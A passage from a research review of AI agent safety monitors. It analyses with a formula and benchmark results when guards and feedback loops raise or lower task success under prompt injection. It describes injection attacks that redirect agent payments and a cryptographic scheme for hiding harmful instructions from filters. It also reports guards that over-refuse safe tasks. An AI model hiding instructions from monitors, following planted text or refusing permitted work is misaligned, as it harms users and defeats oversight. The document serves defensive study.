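A short calculation shows when these losses outweigh whatever a monitor rescues. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an agent without a monitor succeeds with probability q. The monitor flags a share t of the runs that would fail and a share f of the runs that would succeed. Its intervention then rescues a share r of the flagged runs that would have failed, and ruins a share d of the flagged runs that would have succeeded. The monitor gains (1 − q)tr in finished tasks and loses qfd, so the change in the success rate is

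Δ = (1 − q)tr − qfd.

If the monitor ends every run it flags, it rescues no failing runs and ruins every flagged run that would have succeeded, so r = 0 and d = 1. The change is then −qf, which is at most zero. A higher t doesn't help, because ending a failing run doesn't complete its task.

An intervention that sometimes rescues a run can raise the success rate. Let t = 0.9, f = 0.1, r = 0.3 and d = 0.5. For a weak agent with q = 0.3, the gain is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.189 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015, so success rises by 17.4 percentage points. For a strong agent with q = 0.9, the gain is 0.027 and the loss is 0.045, so success falls by 1.8 points. The gain and loss are equal when q = tr/(tr + fd), which is about 0.84 here.

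The same monitor can therefore help a weak agent and hinder a strong one. As agents improve, f has to fall for the monitor to break even. With the other values unchanged, f must be below 6 percent for an agent with q = 0.9 and below about 1.1 percent for one with q = 0.98. If the better agent takes 50 independent steps per task, the 1.1 percent limit allows about one false alarm in 4,500 steps.

These numbers make a safety monitor look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. Without an attacker, most failures are presumably mistakes such as a wrong date, which don't break a safety rule or trigger an alarm. If t is only 0.1, the break-even point drops from 0.84 to about 0.38. An attack lowers q and makes a larger share of failures detectable, and both changes favour a monitor that can rescue runs.

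The model also counts only finished tasks and ignores any harm prevented. It allows for only one intervention per run and treats the four rates as constants, although they vary with the agent and the task. Measuring t and f on recorded runs and putting them into the formula could give the wrong result, because an agent may behave differently once a monitor starts interrupting it. *What Can Be Enforced?* states formally that a guard's accuracy on runs without a gate need not determine the trade-off with the gate in place.

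### Interrupting agents that were about to succeed

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive nearly the same formula and test it. They write the change as p·r − (1 − p)·d, where p is the agent's failure rate. Their r is a share of all failing runs and their d is a share of all successful runs, so they correspond to tr and fd above. Intervention helps if p is greater than d/(r + d).

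Vasudev and colleagues used a small critic model as their monitor, training it to predict from the run so far whether the agent would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, the critic rated failing cases as more likely to fail than successful ones about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or carried out the action and added a warning. The researchers tried both interventions, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, on three agents and three benchmarks.

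On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the agents alone answered 57 to 70 percent correctly. Even with the best variant for each agent, accuracy changed by −2.3, 0 and −25.5 points. On GAIA, a harder test of general assistants, the best changes were −4.4, −4.4 and −30 points. Success rose only on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agents alone completed 6 to 16 percent of tasks. The gains there were 2.8, 1.1 and 0.5 points, and the largest was statistically significant but close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

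A more accurate critic would not have changed much. Vasudev and colleagues tested one agent on HotPotQA and compared the critic's interventions with equally frequent ones made at random moments. The agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with the critic, 49 percent with random interventions and 57 percent with none. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. Nearly all the harmful interruptions happened in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. After an undo, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started unnecessary searches, which triggered further interventions.

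Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from perfect prediction by counting only interventions in runs that fail without them. On HotPotQA, the gain was 4 to 8 points, so intervention rescued about 11 to 18 percent of the failing runs. The 30 percent in the worked example above is optimistic by comparison.

The formula is true by arithmetic if r and d come from the same runs as the result, so a useful test is whether a small pilot predicts later results. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with one agent, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82 percent of the time. It failed about 89 percent of the time, and the full run of 202 tasks did show a gain, but this is only one successful prediction on one kind of task. The critic also looked for failure rather than harm, so the experiment provides no evidence about safety.

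### AgentDojo's injection detector

The injection detector in AgentDojo is the clearest example of a blocking monitor. A small classifier reads every tool result, and if it detects a prompt injection, the system aborts the run. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the detector had "too many false positives" and significantly reduced the agent's usefulness.

Shavit recomputed the results from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 of its tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The detector cut attack success from 45.7 to 7.9 percent, but it also cut task completion in runs without an attack from 67.1 to 42.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals for completion, 56.6 to 77.6 and 31.6 to 52.6, don't overlap. If the whole loss comes from aborted runs, the formula −qf implies that the detector stopped about 37 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

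The detector also made the agent less useful when there was an attack to stop. In the original results, the agent under attack completed 50 percent of its legitimate tasks without a defence and 21 percent with the detector, because the detector discarded the legitimate task along with the attack.

Other defences tested on the same tasks lowered attack success without reducing ordinary completion, so the loss comes from this classifier and the way it ends the run. The result also comes from an old agent. In a pilot with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, Shavit found that none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence. Twenty runs can't rule out an occasional success, and the attack was designed in 2024. But if a newer agent already resists most attacks, a detector has less harm to prevent and still raises false alarms on ordinary tool results.

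### Guards for household robots

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with an embodied agent, one that controls a robot or a simulated body. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, they attached six guards to the same agent in a household simulator. Two of the guards had four versions each, for a total of twelve configurations. They gave the agent 300 safe tasks and 300 harmful instructions disguised with five kinds of jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals.

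If a false alarm's only effect is to end the run, completion should be q(1 − f). The table compares this prediction with the completion Wang and colleagues measured when GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The predictions are calculated from their figures and assume that false alarms are equally common in runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. Harm is the share of harmful instructions that the robot physically carried out. All figures are percentages.

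| Guard | False alarms | Completion, measured | Completion, predicted | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8 | – | 47.7 |
| AgentSpec | 3.4 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama Guard on the plan, with image | 11.7 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 34.1 |
| EMBGuard on the plan, with image | 19.4 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama Guard on the plan, text only | 21.7 | 53.0 | 50.7 | 21.2 |
| EMBGuard on the plan, text only | 31.1 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
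| RoboSafe | 91.0 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Every prediction except the one for RoboSafe is within 2.3 points of the measured value. Wang and colleagues also conclude that usefulness falls mainly because guards wrongly stop safe tasks. RoboSafe does better than predicted, perhaps because it can suggest corrective actions and so sometimes saves a run it has interrupted. It is also by far the safest guard, but the robot is of little use with it because it refuses nine in ten safe tasks.

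When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the twelve configurations ranked in the same order overall. RoboSafe stopped 74.9 percent of the safe tasks, and completion fell from 61.9 to 20.7 percent. No guard raised completion above the unguarded agent's with either planner.

Giving a guard more information did not remove the trade-off. When Llama Guard checked the robot's plan, adding the camera image lowered false alarms from 21.7 to 11.7 percent but raised the share of harmful instructions that got past it from 44 to 66 percent. The image seems to have made the guard more lenient rather than more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenes dilute the warning signs in the text. False alarms also depended on the stage of the check. With DeepSeek, Llama Guard flagged 2.7 percent of safe tasks when it read the user's instruction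 and 18.4 percent when it read the finished plan. A list of small physical actions may look more dangerous out of context than the request behind it.

However, guards varied a lot in how much usefulness was lost for added safety. When Llama Guard read only the instruction, it raised about as few false alarms as AgentSpec, but it reduced harm with GPT-4o to 20.1 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for AgentSpec. With DeepSeek, it cut harm from 41.9 to 17.7 percent and lowered completion by only 2.7 points. These results support the claim that blocking doesn't add finished tasks, but they don't show that a large gain in safety requires a large loss of usefulness.

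### What theory proves about external filters

A mathematical result seems to make the pessimistic case much stronger. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve.

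In the standard example, the solver must compute r^(2^T) mod n, where n is the product of two large primes. This takes about T squarings, and extra computers don't speed it up because the squarings must be done one after another. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to shorten the calculation.

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses the solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
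2. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts needs random bits to choose its words, so the attacker feeds it these.
3. The result reads like any other innocent prompt.
4. The model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one, so it must flag both kinds at almost the same rate. In this extreme case, catching 90 percent of the hidden instructions would mean stopping about 90 percent of innocent prompts too.

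Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters on the model's outputs, showing that these can fail even if they have more computing time than the model. They also show that filters that rewrite prompts can fail if a certain kind of watermark survives the rewriting. They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's internals.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that an external filter will work for every possible model, but they don't show that filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it has to search its prompts for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016.

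A monitor that checks an agent's actions also has an advantage over a prompt filter. An attacker may hide the instruction to steal money, but the agent still has to propose a transfer, and the monitor can check the payee. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. Their theorem about outputs concerns harm that is hard to judge, as in a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

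The theorems also don't predict how much ordinary work a monitor will disrupt. They show only that a filter required to accept innocent prompts will miss attacks. The AgentDojo detector's 25-point loss came from a small classifier that mistook ordinary tool results for attacks and a system that ended the run each time, not from cryptography. Developers can improve both the classifier and the system's response, though no theorem establishes how far.

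## The case that feedback can raise both

A developer can improve the classifier or change what the system does after an alarm, and some researchers think the second matters more. They think a monitored agent loses usefulness mainly because the monitor ends the run. If the monitor instead tells the agent that the note in the file did not come from the user, the agent can ignore the note and pay the gas company. In the success formula, feedback raises r, the share of flagged failing runs that the intervention rescues. It may also lower d, because an agent can sometimes recover from a false alarm.

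The main evidence for this view comes from two systems published in 2026, ToolSafe and TRIAD. In their developers' tests, both made attacks succeed much less often, and agents under attack usually finished more of their legitimate tasks.

### How ToolSafe works

ToolSafe, which Mou and colleagues published in January 2026, describes a guard model called TS-Guard and a feedback loop called TS-Flow.

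1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Before the tool runs, TS-Guard writes a short analysis and makes three judgements: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call stems from a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.
3. If the call looks unsafe, the system adds this output to the agent's context, and the agent can revise the call.

For the bill, TS-Guard should find that the request is harmless, that the transfer to the thief comes from an instruction planted in the note, and that the transfer is unsafe. From these judgements, the agent can tell that the note is the problem and the task is fine. With only a safety rating, the agent would have to guess whether to give up on paying the bill.

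TS-Guard is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that Mou and colleagues trained on 2,193 labelled steps from recorded agent runs. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers for each step, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

r = 1 − ⅓·1[ĥ ≠ h\*] − ⅓·1[v̂ ≠ v\*] − ⅓·1[ŷ ≠ y\*],

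where h, v and y are the judgements on the request, the planted instruction and the call. A hat marks the model's answer, a star marks the correct one, and each bracket counts as 1 if the two differ. An answer with one mistake therefore scores ⅔. The score depends only on whether the judgements are right, so the training doesn't directly reward feedback that helps an agent.

TS-Guard raises few false alarms. On recorded AgentDojo steps, it caught 89.5 percent of unsafe calls. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 7 percent of safe calls, counting "controversial" as a flag. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62 percent of the safe ones.

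### ToolSafe under attack

Mou and colleagues tested ToolSafe on AgentDojo with two agents, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Qwen2.5-14B. They compared it with LlamaFirewall, which ends the run when it detects an attack, and also ran LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard as its guard model. All figures in the table are percentages from runs under attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: completion | Qwen2.5-14B: attack success | Qwen2.5-14B: completion |
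|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.16 | 26.87 | 17.59 | 42.57 |
| LlamaFirewall with GPT-4o-mini | 3.02 | 24.47 | 2.84 | 33.82 |
| LlamaFirewall with TS-Guard | 0.95 | 20.79 | 1.05 | 36.46 |
| ToolSafe | 1.16 | 42.78 | 1.79 | 42.72 |
| ToolSafe's loop with ShieldAgent | 1.35 | 24.86 | 0.93 | 26.44 |
| ToolSafe's loop with Safiron | 7.68 | 22.39 | 6.85 | 25.82 |

The GPT-4o results strongly support feedback. With the same guard model, ending the run and sending feedback both stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent finished about twice as many tasks with feedback. LlamaFirewall also filters its inputs, which may affect the comparison, but the filter alone probably doesn't explain a 22-point gap in completed tasks.

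But feedback didn't help with every guard model. Mou and colleagues also tried the same loop with two guards from other researchers, ShieldAgent and Safiron, and both agents completed fewer tasks than with no defence. The Qwen agent's completion rate fell from 42.57 to about 26 percent. Feedback from a guard that often misjudges calls can distract an agent as much as an attack does.

The Qwen agent also gained almost nothing from ToolSafe itself. Its completion rate rose by 0.15 points to 42.72, but an appendix table lists 41.72, which would make the change a small loss. Only 17.59 percent of attacks on this agent succeeded without ToolSafe, so ToolSafe had fewer hijacked runs to correct.

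The large gain with GPT-4o also started from a low base. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an unmonitored GPT-4o agent that completed 50 percent of its tasks under attack, more than Mou and colleagues' agent completed with ToolSafe. The two agents ran in different software, and the unmonitored one was far less safe than the one with ToolSafe. But the comparison suggests that some of the lost usefulness came from how Mou and colleagues built their agent.

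On Agent Security Bench, ToolSafe cut attack success from between 80 and 95 percent to about 7 percent. Under indirect injection, task completion rose from 48.00 to 49.01 percent with GPT-4o and from 52.25 to 58.12 percent with Qwen. Under direct injection, it rose from 12.50 to 18.87 percent with GPT-4o and from 18.75 to 30.00 percent with Qwen. With LlamaFirewall and TS-Guard, the agents finished only 2.75 and 4.00 percent of tasks under direct injection, because the planted text is in the user's request and the run ends almost immediately. A simpler defence, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, raised GPT-4o's completion under direct injection to 28.05 percent, higher than with ToolSafe, but 66 percent of attacks succeeded.

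According to its abstract, ToolSafe reduces harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average and improves completion by about 10 percent. Across the six comparisons on the two benchmarks, attack success fell by an average of 64.6 percentage points, which matches the claimed reduction. Completion rose by an average of 6.8 points, ranging from 0.15 to 15.9, so "about 10 percent" is high if it means percentage points.

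On AgentDojo, GPT-4o also took fewer steps with ToolSafe's feedback, averaging 3.8 per task instead of 6.4. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps agents waste pursuing the attacker's goal. But the feedback, which agents received about once per task, lengthened the text they had to read by 36 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for Qwen.

### Full feedback and bare ratings

If the explanation is what lets an agent finish its task, a rating alone should stop attacks but help the agent complete fewer tasks than a rating with an explanation. Mou and colleagues tested this with the Qwen agent on Agent Security Bench. Without a guard, 86.5 percent of indirect injections succeeded and the agent completed 52.25 percent of its tasks. When the agent saw only TS-Guard's rating, attack success fell to 26.04 percent and task completion barely changed, at 52.45 percent. When it saw the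 full output, attack success fell to 7.00 percent and task completion rose to 58.12 percent.

So the whole gain in completion came from the explanation. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the feedback view, though it covers one agent and one kind of attack. The explanation also made the agent safer, perhaps because the word "unsafe" alone doesn't identify which instruction the agent should stop following.

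Mou and colleagues also offer an explanation based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next word. Without a guard, the agent's entropy fell steadily as it carried out the attacker's plan. Feedback raised it again at risky steps, which they interpret as the agent exploring safer alternatives. But almost any surprising message might make a model less certain, and the measurement doesn't show that higher entropy caused the better results.

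### TRIAD's three verdicts

TRIAD, published by Sun and colleagues in June 2026, argues that most guards give an agent too little guidance on partly harmful tasks. In the paper's tests on injection attacks, existing guards detected 58.57 percent of the risks on average. When a guard did detect the risk, the agent completed the legitimate task in under 2.31 percent of cases.

TRIAD's guard model, Tri-Guard, therefore chooses between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". After "refuse", the agent writes a refusal and the run ends without another tool call. An "update" comes with an analysis of what the user wants, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, and what is unsafe in the current action. The agent can revise its plan up to three times, and the run ends if Tri-Guard still has not approved it. Of 1,885 update verdicts, 93.4 percent were resolved after one further revision, and only 2.5 percent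 reached the limit.

To train Tri-Guard, Sun and colleagues collected 5,288 agent tasks and had other models carry them out. They labelled each run according to the tools the agent called, marking harmless runs "proceed" and runs on harmful requests "refuse". If the agent had followed a planted instruction during a legitimate task, they labelled the run "update", because there was still useful work to save. GPT-5.4, a larger model, then wrote an analysis and verdict for each run. Sun and colleagues discarded the analyses whose verdict disagreed with the label and trained Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the rest, giving more weight to those GPT-5.4 had written with higher confidence.

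TRIAD was tested with four agents on Agent Security Bench, which paired 51 legitimate tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The planted instructions are to use the attacker's tool and "do NOT use other tools", so an agent that fully obeys them can't finish the user's task. On average over the four agents and both kinds of injection, TRIAD cut attack success from 74.45 to 10.42 percent and raised task completion from 28.45 to 68.60 percent.

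The results behind these averages differ widely between agents. The table shows the results for indirect injection as percentages. It also includes two tests of ToolSafe's guard model, one in ToolSafe's own software and one in TRIAD's.

| Agent | Attack success, no guard | Completion, no guard | Completion, ToolSafe | Completion, TRIAD with TS-Guard | Completion, TRIAD with Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
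| Qwen3-32B | 99.49 | 1.57 | 15.96 | 0.59 | 61.59 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.72 | 36.39 | 10.18 | 13.21 | 81.25 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.17 | 57.72 | 10.05 | 30.61 | 75.14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.43 | 70.42 | – | 52.28 | 72.75 |

TRIAD raised task completion more for agents that were more vulnerable to attack when unguarded. The gain was 60 points for Qwen3-32B, 45 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 17 for Kimi-2.5 and 2 for GPT-5.1. Under direct injection, the gains were 68, 61, 36 and 32 points, from the most vulnerable agent to the least. Four agents are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if the feedback mostly undoes the damage from attacks.

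GPT-5.1 was the most resistant of the four to indirect injection, so its results are the best guide to what feedback does for an agent that already copes fairly well. TRIAD clearly improved safety, cutting attack success from 27.43 to 11.37 percent, but completion rose only from 70.42 to 72.75 percent. This small rise appeared with both wordings of the attack, but both used the same 51 tasks. Direct injection misled GPT-5.1 far more often, so the agent had more room to improve. Under that attack, completion rose from 36.30 to 72.38 percent and attack success fell from 71.86 to 17.40 percent.

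Sun and colleagues also measured harmful requests and their harmless counterparts on AgentHarm, using a combined score,

HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H),

where B is the agent's score on the harmless tasks and H is its harm score, both between 0 and 1. This is the harmonic mean of helpfulness and safety, so it is low if either is low. The average over the four agents rose from 62.42 to 80.92 on a scale of 100, but GPT-5.1 slipped from 80.31 to 79.73. Its harm score fell by 8 points, and false refusals of harmless tasks cost it slightly more than that was worth on this measure.

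Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD's loop with an untrained guard, the original Qwen3.5-9B. Attack success under indirect injection fell to 5.40 percent on average, but completion also fell, from 41.53 to 26.53 percent. The untrained model usually returned "refuse" when it found planted text. With Tri-Guard, completion rose to 72.68 percent, so the gain came from training the guard to return "update" on these tasks. But attack success was higher with Tri-Guard than with the untrained model, at 7.80 versus 5.40 percent under indirect injection and 13.04 versus 5.56 percent under direct injection. The trade-off is much smaller than with blocking, but a guard that gives agents more chances to continue still lets a few more attacks through.

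### ToolSafe in TRIAD's tests

ToolSafe's results in the table are the main challenge to the claim that feedback raises both safety and usefulness. On the three agents Sun and colleagues tested it with, ToolSafe kept the success rate of indirect injections at or below about 10 percent. But task completion fell from 36.39 to 10.18 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 57.72 to 10.05 percent for Kimi-2.5. Completion rose only for Qwen3-32B, which had finished almost nothing without a guard. Sun and colleagues conclude that ToolSafe suppresses attacks largely by discouraging the agent from acting.

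The two papers tested different things, so this isn't clearly a failed replication. They had no agents in common. ToolSafe's biggest gain was on AgentDojo, which Sun and colleagues didn't use. On Agent Security Bench, its own developers found gains of only 1 and 6 points under indirect injection. Sun and colleagues also limited each run to five steps and counted a task as finished only if the agent used all the required tools in the right order.

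The software differed too. In ToolSafe, an agent writes its tool calls as ordinary text in a fixed format, and a small program searches the text for them. Newer models usually call tools through a dedicated interface and often depart from this format. With GPT-5.1, most calls never ran, so Sun and colleagues left that result out. The same problem may have affected the other agents to a lesser degree. With ToolSafe, at least 46 percent of the Kimi-2.5 runs ended with no completed task, no refusal and no successful attack. Lost tool calls or the five-step limit could explain such runs.

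The two papers may also have tested different feedback. Sun and colleagues describe ToolSafe's message to the agent as mainly a generic hint to try safer tools, whereas Mou and colleagues describe sending TS-Guard's full analysis. If the version in TRIAD's tests sent only the hint, its feedback was closer to the bare rating that did not raise completion in Mou and colleagues' own experiment.

But the software can't explain everything. Sun and colleagues also put TS-Guard into TRIAD's loop, where agents call tools through the dedicated interface, and all four agents still had lower completion rates than they did unguarded. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 70.42 to 52.28 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro refused in 87.40 percent of runs. This test has its own flaw. If a guard doesn't use TRIAD's three verdicts, the system sends a message inviting the agent to choose between refusing and revising, and an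 agent that has just read an alarming analysis may well refuse.

The results show that ToolSafe's gains can disappear with a different agent, message or interface, and that the losses can be large for agents that were coping well without a guard. They don't show that the gains originally reported were wrong. In one example from Kachuee and colleagues, ToolSafe's guard stopped an identity theft, but the agent never returned to its research task. Each team found that its own guard performed best, so a comparison by a third group would be valuable.

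### Overlap between training and test data

A guard might score well on a benchmark because it has learned patterns specific to that benchmark. This risk is greater for ToolSafe than for TRIAD, since 1,520 of ToolSafe's 2,193 training steps came from Agent Security Bench. Mou and colleagues trained on three of the benchmark's ten scenarios and tested on the other seven. They then checked for overlap with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. When they compared requests and tool descriptions together, no test case reached a similarity of 0.9 with the training data from that benchmark, and they concluded that there was no leakage.

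That threshold rules out near copies, but the scenarios share a design. About half of the attack tools have names or descriptions that reveal their purpose, so a guard trained on three scenarios can learn to look for these clues and use them in the other seven. TS-Guard was indeed most accurate on this benchmark, at 95 percent, compared with 92 percent on AgentDojo and 85 percent on AgentHarm.

The agent tests may also have included the three training scenarios. Most of the percentages that Mou and colleagues report for these tests are multiples of one eighth of a percentage point, which is consistent with 800 cases. Ten scenarios with 40 attack tools and two tasks each make exactly 800, but seven scenarios with 40 tools each can't. This is only an inference, since a sample of 800 cases from the seven scenarios would produce the same pattern. The AgentDojo results are more reliable evidence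 because none of the training data came from that benchmark, and they include ToolSafe's largest gain.

If ToolSafe did benefit from overlap, its poor results in TRIAD's tests are more striking, because Mou and colleagues had partly trained it on the benchmark those tests used.

Sun and colleagues took no training tasks from Agent Security Bench or AgentHarm, and their check for overlap found no shared strings of ten or more words. However, the check covered only tasks and tool descriptions, not the wording of the planted instructions, which a guard could easily learn to recognize. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, TRIAD kept attack success between 5.9 and 7.6 percent for all five of the benchmark's attack wordings. The result therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, though all five wordings come from the same source and none was adjusted to get past Tri-Guard.

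### Feedback when nobody is attacking

In ToolSafe's and TRIAD's injection tests, the agent went wrong because someone planted an instruction. Feedback might also help an agent that endangers the user's data through carelessness. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested this with an agent that operates a computer. They took ordinary tasks the agent could already complete and changed the surroundings so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user wants to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history, which also contains entries the agent should keep.

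A guard model checked each action before it ran. If the guard flagged an action, the agent received an explanation and could propose another, with at most two retries before the run ended. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the guard on Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Without the guard, the agent finished 62.2 percent of the 45 tasks safely and caused damage while finishing the other 37.8 percent. With the guard, safe completion stayed at 62.2 percent and unsafe completion fell to 33.3 percent. The guard's feedback turned one unsafe run into a safe success, but the guard also halted one unsafe run and one that would have succeeded. These changes are too few to show whether feedback helped or hurt completion, but it clearly didn't produce gains like those seen when the agent was under attack.

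This is likely because the guard often failed to detect the danger, and feedback can correct a run only if the guard identifies what is wrong. The guard classified 79.9 percent of actions correctly in a broader test, but only 50 percent of actions from the altered tasks. A planted instruction is often recognizable from its wording, whereas deleting the whole browser history looks like a reasonable way to remove part of it.

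A guard can also intervene in milder ways than objecting to an action. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) built TrajSafe, a monitor for long conversations in which a user pursues a harmful goal a little at a time. The monitor can let the assistant answer normally, or have it ask about the user's purpose, limit what its answer contains, steer towards a safer goal, or refuse. They trained the monitor by reinforcement learning and left the assistant unchanged. Half of the reward was for a harmless conversation and half for intervening sparingly. The monitor earned all of the second half if it never intervened when the user's goal was harmless, or intervened once or twice when the goal was malicious.

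The monitor cut the share of malicious conversations with a harmful answer from 86.36 to 9.85 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.39 to 0.76 percent for GPT-5-mini. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 8.90 to 11.64 percent for Llama and from 12.33 to 15.07 percent for GPT-5-mini. Each increase is four conversations out of 146, so both may be due to chance. A conventional guard that checked only the user's messages raised Llama's false refusals to 55.48 percent and left more harmful answers. Graded interventions preserved most of the assistant's usefulness but did not increase it. Guo and colleagues studied conversations rather than agents with tools. Such an agent may be unable to ask a clarifying question because the user isn't there to answer.

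*StepGuard* takes a similar approach for agents that use tools. Its developers trained the guard to balance missed attacks against false alarms, and *StepGuard* reports that attack success fell by 77.3 percent while completion fell by 2.8 points.

### Training the agent and the monitor together

Mou and colleagues note that they trained TS-Guard separately from the agents it advises, and that agents sometimes fail to act on its feedback. They suggest training the two together, so that the guard learns which feedback works and the agent learns to use it.

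For chatbots, researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University had already done this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained a conversation model together with a feedback model that reads its answers. If the feedback model judges an answer unsafe or needlessly cautious, it explains why, and the conversation model tries again. The conversation model earns a reward of 1 for an answer that is both safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's reward is

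R = αDL + λL + γF.

Here D is the conversation model's reward after the feedback minus its reward before. It is +1 if the feedback turns a bad answer into a good one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it changes nothing. L is 1 if the feedback model judged the original answer correctly, F is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights. Because D is multiplied by L, the feedback model gets no reward for improving an answer it misjudged. Without this multiplication, its judgements became less accurate during training.

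Unsafe answers to a set of adversarial prompts fell from 39.0 to 4.6 percent. On a separate set of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts, unnecessary refusals fell from 45.3 to 9.9 percent. Both safety and usefulness improved, and usefulness improved on prompts that involved no attack. But the original model refused nearly half of these harmless prompts, so feedback had much to correct. Conventional guards reduced helpfulness most in systems that seldom refused unnecessarily to begin with.

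Even before the joint training, feedback between the two models reduced both kinds of error, but the feedback model intervened too often. Training made it more selective. The researchers also tested replacing its explanations with a standard sentence based on the correct labels, so the feedback was always accurate but lacked detail. This worked less well than the trained model's explanations, especially for getting the conversation model to reverse a refusal. The result supports ToolSafe's finding that a rating alone isn't enough, and it is stronger evidence because the ratings here were always correct.

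Work on tool-using agents has come close to joint training. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) keeps the agent's model fixed and improves the safety system around it while the agent works through a series of tasks. After each task, the system updates its written safety rules, stored experiences and permissions. The guard model gets further training after 512 tasks, with a reward that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. Over 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 74.71 percent without protection to 14.01 percent, and completion rose from 22.66 to 76.08 percent.

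Training the guard contributed little to this gain, since completion was already 75.20 percent with an unchanged guard and evolving rules. Cheng and colleagues also gave the system the benchmark's verdict on each finished task, which would seldom be available in real use. Of the 1,024 tasks, 620 came from Agent Security Bench and covered only 31 groups of legitimate tasks, so each group came up about 20 times with different attacks. The system discards task names, but it may still have learned how to do these tasks as well as how to do them safely.

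Two other systems also change the agent. *SafeEvolve* (2026) trains an agent while improving its written safety guidance, and reports that 0.50 percent of indirect injections on Agent Security Bench succeeded afterward. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an agent to defend itself against an attacking model that improves at the same time. Mou and colleagues proposed training a tool-using agent together with a separate guard model that gives it feedback, which neither system does.

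## The case for narrow restrictions and targeted removal

Feedback lets an agent recover after a monitor objects to its plan. Other researchers try to avoid the need for recovery. They think monitors prevent useful work by intervening too broadly, as when a detector ends a whole run because of one bad paragraph. If a defence removes only the planted text, or only the powers a task doesn't need, the agent should be able to carry on as if nobody had attacked it. In the success formula, such a defence lowers f, the rate at which a monitor flags runs that would have succeeded, and d, the rate at which it then ruins those runs.

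### Four ways to protect one payment

Consider again the agent that has to pay a bill from a file containing an attacker's note.

The simplest defence, which some papers call sandwich prompting, is to repeat the user's request after every tool result. The agent reads the file, including the note, and then rereads the request to pay the bill. This defence does not remove or block anything.

A tool filter, which limits the agent to tools chosen before it opens the file, doesn't help here because the thief needs the same transfer tool as the user. It works better when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. In Shavit's example, a user wants a summary of a networking event and the other guests' email addresses. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan for this task lists only calendar and contact lookups, so Shavit's audit blocks the email and allows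 the lookups.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes DataFilter, a text filter that sits between the tool and the agent. It reads the user's request and the file, then returns a copy of the file without the note. The agent still sees the amount due and the account number, so it can still pay.

A policy check examines the transfer and leaves the text unchanged. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) builds such a check from a written policy. Under its banking policy, the agent may send money only to a recipient whom the user has identified in the conversation or who appears in the account's history. When the agent tries to send $50 to the attacker, the check blocks the call and returns the rule that the agent broke. But the biller's account number appears only in the file, so the check also blocks the legitimate payment.

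### Why repeating the request helps

In the AgentDojo logs that Shavit recomputed, repeating the request in the agent's input made GPT-4o both safer and more useful. When there was no attack, it raised task completion from 67.1 to 82.9 percent, or 12 more of the 76 tasks. It also cut attack success from 45.7 to 25.4 percent.

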